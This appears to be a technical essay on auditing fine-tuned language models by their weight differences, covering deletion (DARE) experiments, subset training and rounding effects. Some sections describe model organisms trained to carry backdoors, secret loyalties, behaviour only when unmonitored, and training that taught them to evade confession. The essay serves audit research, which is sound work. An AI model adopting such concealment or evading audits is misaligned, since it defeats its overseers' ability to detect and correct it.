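# What redundancy in fine-tuning updates means for auditing models by their weight differences

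## Weight diffs and what an auditor wants from them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. The weight diff is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, entry by entry. The original weights and the diff together completely determine the tuned model, so whatever the training put into the model, intended or not, must be in the diff in some form. The diff is therefore an obvious place to look for an auditor who has both sets of weights.

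Developers already audit models before release. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for tendencies that included sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Routine updates can produce that habit. OpenAI rolled back some updates to GPT-4o because of it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. The training data behind an update are often undisclosed or too large to work through, as Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. In those cases, the weights may be the best available record of what the update did.

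### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations vary with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Most weights are in matrices. A linear layer multiplies a vector of activations *a* by a matrix *W* and outputs *W·a*.

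The layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, communicate through a running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector starts as a list of numbers representing the token. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is thus the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a change that fine-tuning makes to one layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

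Now give the base and tuned versions of one linear layer the same input *a*. Their outputs differ by

W_tuned·a − W_base·a = (W_tuned − W_base)·a = ΔW·a

where ΔW is the weight diff for that matrix. For a single layer, then, the diff predicts the change in output exactly. For a whole model it does not, because after the first altered layer the two models no longer have the same activations. If the tuned model's activations at some layer are *a′* instead of *a*, the outputs differ by ΔW·a + W_tuned·(a′ − a), and the second term holds the accumulated effect of every earlier change.

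The identity also shows why ΔW is hard to interpret alone, since its effect depends on the activations it multiplies. A large entry has little effect on ordinary prompts if they never produce the activations needed for it to matter. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the simplest case, it could be a ΔW whose product with *a* is close to zero on normal text and large when the trigger is present.

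### Post-training and the choice of a base

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large corpus. All later training is called post-training, and it comes in three main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a set of example replies. Preference training uses judgments about which replies are better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse reply in a pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade can come from an objective check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply. Training on these predicted ratings is called reinforcement learning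 from human feedback (RLHF).

Current pipelines chain many such stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with eight stages: SFT, then reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The SFT stage alone used 27 billion tokens, which indicates how much data an auditor would have to read.

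With eight stages there are many possible diffs. Writing W₀ for the starting weights and W₈ for the final ones,

W₈ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W₈ − W₇)

The total diff combines the changes from all the stages, and these partly cancel where two stages moved a weight in opposite directions. An auditor who suspects the RLHF stage should therefore subtract W₇. "Base model" here means the checkpoint from which the suspected stage started, even if it was already a finished chat model.

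Outsiders can choose their base only if the developer has published the checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release of every stage of training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used stage-by-stage checkpoints from the OLMo and Apertus model families to follow post-training. *Olmo 3* notes that the pretrained base of Qwen 3 32B is not public, so an outsider cannot compute even the total diff for that model.

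### The size and shape of a diff

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix and learns a change of the form ΔW = B·A, up to a scaling constant, where B has only *r* columns and A only *r* rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 64 adjusts about 524,000, or 3% as many. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to the hypothesis that fine-tuning updates have low intrinsic rank, meaning that they act along few independent directions. A LoRA diff is low in rank but generally not sparse, because multiplying B by A usually fills the matrix with nonzero entries.

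Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the directions explicit. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value, in order from strongest to weakest. A small example:

```
[3  1]   [2  2]   [ 1 -1]
[1  3] = [2  2] + [-1  1]
```

The first piece acts only along the direction (1, 1), which the matrix stretches to (4, 4). The second acts only along (1, −1), which becomes (2, −2). The singular values are therefore 4 and 2. The ordinary rank is 2 because neither is zero, but that count ignores how unequal they are. Stable rank accounts for this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value, which gives (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25. With singular values of 4 and 4 the stable rank would be 2, and with 4 and 0.1 it would be barely above 1. A stable rank near 1 gives an auditor some hope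 that one direction holds most of the change.

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the developer tuned the model. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, fully fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found the energy of the diff spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, measured by the participation ratio, which counts effective directions differently from stable rank. At matched task performance, LoRA concentrated comparable energy into at most *r* directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA also introduces strong new singular vectors into the tuned matrices, whereas full fine-tuning makes small adjustments to the existing ones. A method that succeeds on LoRA diffs may therefore fail on diffs from full fine-tuning.

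Distance between weights is also not distance between behaviours. For the latter the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. If the base model gives token *t* the probability P(t) and the tuned model gives it Q(t), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t))

summed over all tokens. Suppose the base model puts 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no", and the tuned model puts 50% on each. The divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the distributions match, and swapping the two models generally changes the result.

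Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared KL divergence and the magnitude of the weight change as predictors of forgetting, the loss of older skills during fine-tuning. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, with R² = 0.96 in a small image-classification model and 0.71 in language models. The magnitude of the weight change did not predict it consistently. Forgetting is only one consequence of fine-tuning, but the result suggests that a small diff may not be harmless. KL divergence can also miss rare changes in behavior, because it is an average over whatever prompts the auditor picks. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and raises the divergence there to 10, it adds only 0.00001 to the average.

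### Four questions for an audit

Goel and colleagues define the general problem as answering a plain-language question about how a model and its fine-tuned version differ, given both models. This definition is useful because researchers can build test cases with known answers. The questions it covers vary greatly in difficulty. The table separates four of them and applies each to a backdoor, sycophancy and a new goal.

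| Question | Backdoor | Sycophancy | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything unusual change? | Is there a change that the declared training task does not account for? | Does the tuned model agree with users more than the base model did? | Have odd habits appeared across unrelated topics? |
| What is it? | The trigger and the response to it | The users and the errors that draw agreement | The aim that the separate habits serve |
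| Which weights carry it? | Those whose removal disables the trigger and little else | Those whose removal restores honest disagreement | Those whose removal ends all the habits together |
| Can an auditor rule it out? | Only if no trigger of any form works | Only if no topic or user brings out undue agreement | Only if no situation brings out pursuit of the aim |

Answering one question can leave the others open. Goel and colleagues built a backdoored model that refers to American professional basketball if and only if the user's message opens with an access code beginning 432. An auditor could notice that the diff is odd without learning that it involves basketball, or could learn the topic without finding the code. Their own test covers only the topic. Sycophancy is difficult for a different reason, because the base model was probably somewhat sycophantic already, so the auditor has to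 judge the amount. Finding the weights that carry a behaviour matters mostly for repair, and a good description of the behaviour may not help to find them.

Ruling something out is the most demanding of the four because it is a claim about every possible input. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show that finding nothing in a prompting test may be weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review the replies, and five controls without the hidden behaviour. They tried ten attacks on each model, with 100 replies per attack, and the behaviours appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. Briefly fine-tuning a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples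 of the suspected behaviour did separate the groups, but an auditor must already have a behaviour in mind to use this method.

### Two test beds

Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's hidden behaviours to check an audit against, so researchers test audit methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour.

The largest collection, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and a parallel set made from the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Flattery, Self-Promotion and Emotional Bond, in which the model steers users towards attachment, show up in ordinary conversation. Other behaviours appear only in particular settings. The Secret Loyalty models lean towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the Data Poisoning models insert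 encoded messages about AI welfare, but only into what appears to be synthetic training data. Defer-To-Users is plain sycophancy, while Contextual Optimism adds something close to a backdoor, since the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrations of the behaviour and half ordinary chat. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour, framed as reports on PRISM-4, a fictional AI system whose role the model later plays. Both methods use rank-64 LoRA. An automated attacker then tries to extract confessions (replies that state the hidden behaviour), and a second round of training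 teaches the model to give evasive replies instead. That round uses either SFT or Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which is preference training on unpaired good and bad examples.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that concealment training with KTO cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% for document-trained models, and from about 9% to about 1% for transcript-trained ones. This second round of training adds a new LoRA adapter (a pair of thin matrices) while the first stays frozen, and the released model contains the sum of the two. An auditor who subtracts Llama's weights therefore gets the behaviour and its concealment mixed together.

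The benchmark scores an audit method by giving it as a tool to an investigator, a language model that questions the target and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which samples raw text continuations from many varied openings. The average across all tools ranged from 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT concealment to 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO, so an overall success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of targets. The benchmark may be too easy in another respect, as its designers caution that narrow, deliberate fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges diffusely.

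The second test bed stands in for a new goal. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), with a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A public version followed from Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, again on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Training had three stages:

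1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, for example that they favour recipes with chocolate in them, or numbers with needless decimal places.
2. DPO rewarded replies that exploited 46 of these biases. The researchers held five back as a test.
3. A further round of DPO taught concealment, which corresponds to the remaining bias: a heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour.

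The original used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the second stage. In the replication, each stage added a rank-256 LoRA adapter, so the summed diff can have rank up to 768.

The case for calling this a goal rather than a list of 46 habits rests on the five biases held back from DPO. DPO made the model exploit those more too, but the model had already been trained on text about them in the first stage. A stricter test described entirely new biases in the prompt, and the Llama version showed only a small effect, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The evidence for a general aim in the public model is therefore weaker than the word "goal" suggests. An auditor could also list the habits without finding the aim. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a method that elicited admissions of 16 of the 52 behaviours from the replicated model, but never a statement that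 it was optimizing for reward-model scores.

All of this assumes that a weight diff is a readable record of what training did. That assumption is in doubt because keeping a random half of the diff's entries and doubling them often reproduces most of the tuned model's measured behaviour. This redundancy might make it easier for an auditor to learn from the diff what the model learned, if the same information is in so many places that even a rough reading picks it up. But if almost any half will do, no particular entry is necessary, and pointing to the entries that "contain" a backdoor may explain nothing. Deleting half the entries could also remove a rare behaviour, and a test that never triggers that behaviour would not detect the loss.

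## How much of a fine-tuning update can be deleted

Researchers have gathered evidence for this redundancy in three ways that are easy to confuse. In deletion experiments, they take a finished diff, set some of its entries to zero and test what remains. In random-subset training, they choose some weights at random before training and update only those. In selected-subset training, they run ordinary training to see which weights change, then repeat the run while updating only those weights. Only the deletion experiments test the diff an auditor has. The training experiments support the separate claim that many different diffs would have produced about the same scores.

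Training only some of a model's weights can work even when deleting part of a finished update does not. Suppose two weights each multiply an input of 1, the model adds the results, and the task needs the sum to rise by 2. If training raises each weight by 1, an auditor can delete either change, double the other and still get 2. But if training raises one weight by 3 and lowers the other by 1, the sum also rises by 2, yet deleting one change and doubling the other gives 6 or −2. Training a single weight from the start would still have worked, because that weight would have risen by the full 2.

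### Deleting entries from a finished diff

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced the standard deletion method, drop-and-rescale (DARE). It has three steps:

1. Keep each entry of the diff with probability p, the keep rate, and set the others to zero.
2. Divide the kept entries by p.
3. Add the result to the base weights and run the model, with no further training.

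At a keep rate of 0.5, an entry of 0.0004 becomes either 0.0008 or 0, so its average over many random draws is still 0.0004. (The DARE literature usually gives the share dropped, so a drop rate of 0.9 there is a keep rate of 0.1 here.)

Yu and colleagues tested this on Llama-family models that developers had tuned for instruction following, mathematics or code, using benchmarks such as GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Scores held up well at a keep rate of 0.1. Larger models could lose more of the diff. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 1% of its diff, while the 7B and 13B versions failed at that level.

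The division by p was essential. Yu and colleagues compared the activations of WizardMath-7B before and after deletion, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the division, similarity stayed above 0.95 even with 90% of the entries deleted. Without it, similarity fell to about 0.85 with half the entries deleted and 0.68 with 90% deleted.

Choosing the entries at random also matters, which may surprise an auditor who expects the largest entries to hold the behaviour. Keeping the largest 30% of entries in 7B models gave a GSM8K score of 46.7, but rescaling those entries lowered it to 0.4. Dividing by p restores the right average only if the kept entries are typical, and the largest entries are not. DARE did better than keeping the largest entries in most of the researchers' comparisons, especially at low keep rates.

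DARE can also fail completely with the wrong base model. The developers of WizardCoder-Python-13B started from a Code Llama model, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. The entries of the diff are usually within 0.0002 of zero when Code Llama is the base, but often exceed 0.01 when Llama 2 is. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and deleted just 10% of the entries, the HumanEval score fell from 63.4 to 0. They concluded that DARE is reliable when entries are within about 0.002 of zero. An auditor who subtracts too early a checkpoint may therefore see no redundancy in the diff, even if the update from the last stage of training is highly redundant.

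This redundancy does not extend to the model's full weights. When Yu and colleagues deleted 10% of WizardMath-13B's fine-tuned weights, instead of 10% of the diff, its GSM8K score fell from 64.2 to 0.4.

#### Where deletion breaks down

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of the method in *DARE the Extreme*. At a keep rate of 0.05, MetaMath-7B fell only from 65.5 to 58.2 on GSM8K, but Abel-7B fell from 58.3 to 37.3 and a fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B fell from 42.0 to 0. At 0.01, all four models they tested this way scored 0.

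Part of the trouble at such low keep rates is the rescaling. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies each surviving entry by 100, which also magnifies the effects of chance in which entries survived. The successor method, DAREx, uses a smaller multiplier, chosen either by testing on labelled examples or by finding the value that brings the pruned model's outputs closest to the original's. With a multiplier chosen on labelled examples, the four models scored between 19 and 36 at a keep rate of 0.01, so the scores of 0 overstated how much information the deletion destroyed.

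Another of their models, MetaMath-llema-7B, is a counterexample to the claim that a random half is enough. It scored 64.5 on GSM8K with its full diff, 51.0 after DARE removed 10% of it, and 0 after DARE removed 30% or 50%. Keeping the largest half of the entries gave 47.5. The model's training included Proof-Pile-2, a large mathematical corpus, and the entries in its diff averaged 0.017 in size, far above the range in which Yu and colleagues found DARE reliable. The claim therefore applies only to diffs with small entries, and an auditor should check their size before relying on it.

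Developers can also make a diff more or less redundant. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with and without a penalty on the size of the diff. Both versions were about 90% accurate before deletion. Deleting 99% of the diff reduced accuracy to 51%, about chance, in the model trained without the penalty, but only to 88% in the model trained with it.

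When they deleted 90% of the LoRA parameters and rescaled the rest, sentiment accuracy fell from 94% to 48%, though a better multiplier restored it to 90%. Each entry of the thin matrix B contributes to an entire row of ΔW, so deleting one entry changes that whole row. To apply DARE in the usual sense to a LoRA-trained model organism, an auditor should first multiply B by A, then delete entries of the product.

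#### Finer measurements

A benchmark score can stay the same while the model's probabilities shift, so *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures the damage from deletion with KL divergence. It reports the divergence between the model after deletion and the intact tuned model as a percentage of the divergence that fine-tuning produced. Zero means that deletion left the outputs unchanged, and 100% means that it moved them about as far as fine-tuning had.

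One of the six published diffs in this test, from OLMo-2-1B, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an objective check grades the model's outputs. For this diff, the damage was 0.2% at a keep rate of 0.5, 2.0% at 0.1 and 22% at 0.01. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it was 4.8% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.1. Diffs resembling those from SFT had broken down by 0.1. That looks worse than the benchmark results for SFT models at the same rate, perhaps because the benchmarks missed such shifts in probability. Shiromani derived a formula that predicts the damage fairly well until deletion fails.

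These are the best available measurements with exactly half of the update deleted, and they favour the redundancy claim. But they are averages over about 51,000 tokens of ordinary web, chat, mathematical and code text, so they might not show the loss of a rarely triggered backdoor.

In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about RL. After training, they deleted a random half of the SFT diff and a random half of the RL diff, then averaged pass@1, the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, over six reasoning tests. The SFT model's score fell from 29.3 to 28.4, and the RL model's fell from 35.5 to 29.9. They took this to mean that SFT updates are redundant and RL updates are not.

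However, Yuan and colleagues did not rescale the surviving entries, so their deletion also halved the average size of the update. The RL model may simply have needed the update at full strength. Shiromani's results make that explanation plausible, although the two studies tested different models. Until someone repeats Yuan's experiment with the surviving entries doubled, it is weak evidence against redundancy in RL.

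The same problem affects a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the last six visual blocks of CLIP models in five image-classification settings. They then kept a random sixth of the changes to the main weight matrices and restored the rest to their original values. The random selections recovered between 26% and 61% of the improvement in loss, depending on the setting. This is far from full recovery, but a sixth is much less than a half, and they again did not rescale the changes they kept. This left the update at a sixth of its average strength, so recovering more than a sixth of the improvement is arguably a sign of redundancy.

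In each setting, ten different random selections gave almost the same result. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, for instance, all ten random selections of a sixth of the entries recovered about 28%. But when Liao and colleagues kept the same number of entries from only the value and output matrices of the attention layers, they recovered 50%. Some parts of a diff can therefore contribute more per entry than others, even when the diff is redundant.

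### Training a random subset

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) asked how few weights RLVR needs to update. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the older idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. Finding such a subnetwork usually took repeated rounds of pruning, but Adewuyi and colleagues chose theirs at random.

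Before training, the researchers randomly picked 1% of the entries in every weight tensor. At each step they computed gradients for the full model but set the gradients of the other 99% to zero, so those weights never changed. They repeated this with 20 random selections on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on competition mathematics for 100 steps and testing on GSM8K and MATH-500. Nearly all of the 20 runs matched or beat training every weight.

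The subsets barely overlapped. Two random subsets, each containing 1% of the weights, share about 1% of their members. That is 0.005 of all the weights in the two subsets combined, and Adewuyi and colleagues measured the same fraction. Results stayed close to those of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and deteriorated sharply at 0.01%. At 1%, training a random subset also worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer.

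Training the 1% subsets required a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 for full training. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so moving 1% of the weights 100 times as far gives about the same total movement as full training. DARE makes a similar adjustment when it keeps 1% of the entries in an update and multiplies them by 100.

Yet DARE at that rate reduced the GSM8K scores of Deng and colleagues' 7B models to 0. The comparison is loose, since those models were larger and trained differently, but it fits the toy example. Weights trained as a subset can adjust to the absence of the others, whereas entries that survive deletion keep the values that training had tuned to work alongside the missing ones.

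A related experiment by Yuan and colleagues gave less encouraging results for RL. They dropped a new random half of the gradient at every step, so every weight still received some training. The final score was 0.7 points below normal for SFT and 4.2 points below for RL. They kept the learning rate the same, which may explain part of the difference from the 1% runs.

The evidence for random subsets has other limits. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and sorting names, and training collapsed more often with a mask than without one. Adewuyi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random subsets sufficed for SFT on language tasks but failed on vision tasks. None of these experiments involved training a backdoor or a new goal.

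If the result extends to such behaviours, two developers, or one developer on two occasions, could instil the same behaviour by changing almost entirely different sets of weights. A list of the weights that changed in one backdoored model would then not help an auditor recognize the same backdoor in another.

### Training the weights that reinforcement learning changed

Ordinary RL seems to change only a small subset of a model's weights, even without being constrained to. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. It treated a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this count, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while the SFT stages it examined left only 6%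 to 15% unchanged.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the diffs had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A LoRA diff is the reverse, with low rank but few zeros.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change is enough. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained from the starting checkpoint on the same data with all other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate reasoning steps. The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones, with an average of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 on MATH-500 for PRIME.

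They also report that the restricted and full runs ended with nearly identical weights. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and at 0.0001 all matched. The looser test may be too easy, because even the checkpoint from before training might match the trained one at almost every weight. A typical weight in models of this kind is about 0.01, and Shiromani found that published DPO stages change the weights by at most about a thousandth of their norm, so a typical change is around 0.00001 or less.

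The subset of weights that fine-tuning changes is partly the same from run to run. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed of a DPO run, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. When they varied the seed, data and algorithm together, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, and 33% in the reverse direction, against 23% and 13% expected by chance.

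This shows that the weights RL happens to change are sufficient, and that the starting model partly determines which weights those are. It does not show that only those weights would suffice, and the random subsets of Adewuyi and colleagues count against that stronger claim, because they worked despite being chosen without any information about which weights full training would have changed.

The next table collects the main results. For the training experiments, the share is the part of the weights that training could update.

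| Experiment | Model | Share kept or trained | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and rescale (Yu and colleagues) | WizardCoder-Python-13B, with Llama 2 as base | 90% | HumanEval | 63.4 → 0 |
| Delete and rescale (Deng and colleagues) | MetaMath-7B | 5% | GSM8K | 65.5 → 58.2 |
| Same | Abel-7B | 5% | GSM8K | 58.3 → 37.3 |
| Same | MetaMath-llema-7B | 50% | GSM8K | 64.5 → 0 |
| Delete and rescale (Shiromani) | OLMo-2-1B, RLVR stage | 50% | Damage as share of tuning's KL | 0.2% |
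| Same | OLMo-2-1B, RLVR stage | 1% | Same | 22% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50% | Same | 4.8% |
| Delete without rescaling (Yuan and colleagues) | Reasoning model, SFT | 50% | Average pass@1 | 29.3 → 28.4 |
| Same | Reasoning model, RL | 50% | Average pass@1 | 35.5 → 29.9 |
| Delete without rescaling (Liao and colleagues) | CLIP, five settings | 17% | Loss improvement recovered | 26–61% |
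| Train a random subset (Adewuyi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1% | GSM8K and MATH-500 | Nearly all of 20 runs match or beat full training |
| Train a selected subset (Mukherjee and colleagues) | DPO run | Weights that changed in the full run | Average of five tests | 40.3 → 41.9 |
| Same | PRIME run | Weights that changed in the full run | MATH-500 | 69.8 → 72.2 |

### Unchanged weights and rounding

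The number of weights that appear unchanged depends on how precisely they are stored. Most developers run and publish models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, so a single step moves a weight by about a twentieth of that gap, and the weight usually looks unchanged after rounding.

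Whether small steps add up depends on the training software. Many pipelines keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and round it to bf16 only for computation. Small steps then accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. Without a master copy, rounding erases each small step immediately, and the weight may never change.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the first arrangement. In five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the rounded weights were the same from one RL step to the next. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, so a lack of training signal was not the cause. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. Their figure for unchanged weights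 applies to single steps, so it is not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' totals for whole training runs.

Shiromani measured the second arrangement, with SFT and DPO runs of 600 steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without a 32-bit copy, the share of weights that could not move depended heavily on the learning rate:

- 99% at a learning rate of 0.0000005
- 90–91% at 0.000005
- 36–46% at 0.00005

At the two lower rates, the same recipe with a 32-bit copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far. The frozen weights in these runs are not evidence of which weights the task needed.

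Rounding when the developer saves the model has a similar effect. Shiromani repeated the published DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice, keeping 32-bit weights throughout, and then rounded the results to bf16. After rounding, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the starting checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the published model. This suggests that rounding at save time explains nearly all the weights that appear unchanged in that diff. Miahi and Belilovsky cite similar evidence from *RL's Razor*, where the update's sparsity disappeared when training used 32-bit precision throughout.

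Rounding may also explain much of the contrast between RL and SFT, because smaller weight changes are more likely to be rounded away. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Shiromani examined, SFT stages moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, while RLVR runs that started directly from a pretrained model moved them by 0.15% or less. Mukherjee and colleagues found that whether the training was RL did not by itself determine how many weights changed. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. They attribute the sparsity to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. That could well be right, but the reason may be that such text produces smaller changes, which rounding then hides.

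The number format could explain even the overlap between runs. bf16 values are closer together for small weights, so an update too small to change a large weight can still change a small one. Two runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, so their changes would tend to appear in the same places. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their overlap with that of uniformly random subsets. Comparing it with random subsets of equally small weights would show how much of the overlap weight size doesn't explain.

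A diff between two bf16 checkpoints shows exactly how the published models differ, but its zeros are poor evidence that training left those weights alone or that a behaviour is stored in the other weights. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that random deletion is safe. If 90% of a diff's entries are zero, an auditor can discard those without any loss, but deleting a random half of the diff would still remove about half of the entries that did change.

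## Why a random half can be enough

At a keep rate of 0.5, drop-and-rescale changes each entry of the diff to either zero or twice its value, so every entry is off by 100%. The model can still behave almost as before because each of its outputs is a sum over thousands of entries, and the errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on both the diff and the prompt.

### The error in one output

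One output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If fine-tuning changed the weight on input x_i by Δ_i, the diff contributes

s = Σ Δ_i x_i

Drop-and-rescale multiplies each term by a random factor, which is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The factor averages p · (1/p) = 1, and its variance is p · (1/p²) − 1 = (1−p)/p. The deletions are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

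mean after deletion = s

variance after deletion = ((1−p)/p) · Σ Δ_i² x_i²

The multiplier (1−p)/p is 1 at a keep rate of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01. Yu and colleagues divide by p because this makes the mean correct at every keep rate. But an auditor runs the model with one random draw, not the average of many, so the important quantity is how far that draw is from the mean.

The table compares three diffs at a keep rate of 0.5, for a layer with 4,096 inputs, a common width for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all three diffs, every nonzero term Δ_i x_i has the same size c.

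| Terms | Intended sum | Typical error | Error as share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 terms, all of one sign | 4,096c | 64c | 1.6% |
| 4,096 terms, random signs | about 64c | 64c | about 100% |
| One term, the rest zero | c | c | 100% |

The error from random deletion grows with the square root of the number of terms. If the terms have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to their number, so the error becomes small relative to the sum. But if the signs are random, the sum also grows only with the square root, and the error is as large as the sum. With a single term, deletion either removes it or doubles it, with equal probability, so the output is always wrong.

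One number covers all three cases. Define

N = (Σ Δ_i x_i)² / Σ Δ_i² x_i²

which is roughly the number of terms that pull in the same direction. The squared error, as a share of the squared sum, is then (1−p)/(pN). N is 4,096 when all the terms agree, about 1 when their signs are random, and exactly 1 for a single term. With N at 4,096, even a keep rate of 0.01 gives an error of only 16%.

Deng and colleagues proved a related bound. With high probability, the error on one output stays below a multiple of the square root of Σ Δ_i² x_i², and the multiple grows as the keep rate falls. They listed a large average term among the causes of failure. A larger average does increase the absolute error, but it increases the intended sum at least as fast, so the relative error, which measures how much of the tuning survives, doesn't grow. The absolute error also matters because it is noise added to everything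 else the layer computes, which could explain why deletion fails on diffs with large entries.

### Why the terms tend to agree

The way training works tends to produce terms of the same sign. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is the input x_i multiplied by a number g, the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight by −η·g·x_i. If the model then receives the same input again, that change contributes

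(−η·g·x_i) · x_i = −η·g·x_i²

A square is never negative, so all the terms have the same sign. The Adam optimizer's first step is about the same size for every weight, so each term becomes η·|x_i|, and the terms again all have the same sign.

For an unrelated input x′, the contribution is −η·g·x_i·x′_i, which can have either sign. The same diff can therefore be highly redundant on prompts that resemble the training data and barely redundant on others. A real diff also combines many steps on many examples, and different steps may push the same weight in opposite directions, so its terms share a sign less often than those of a single step.

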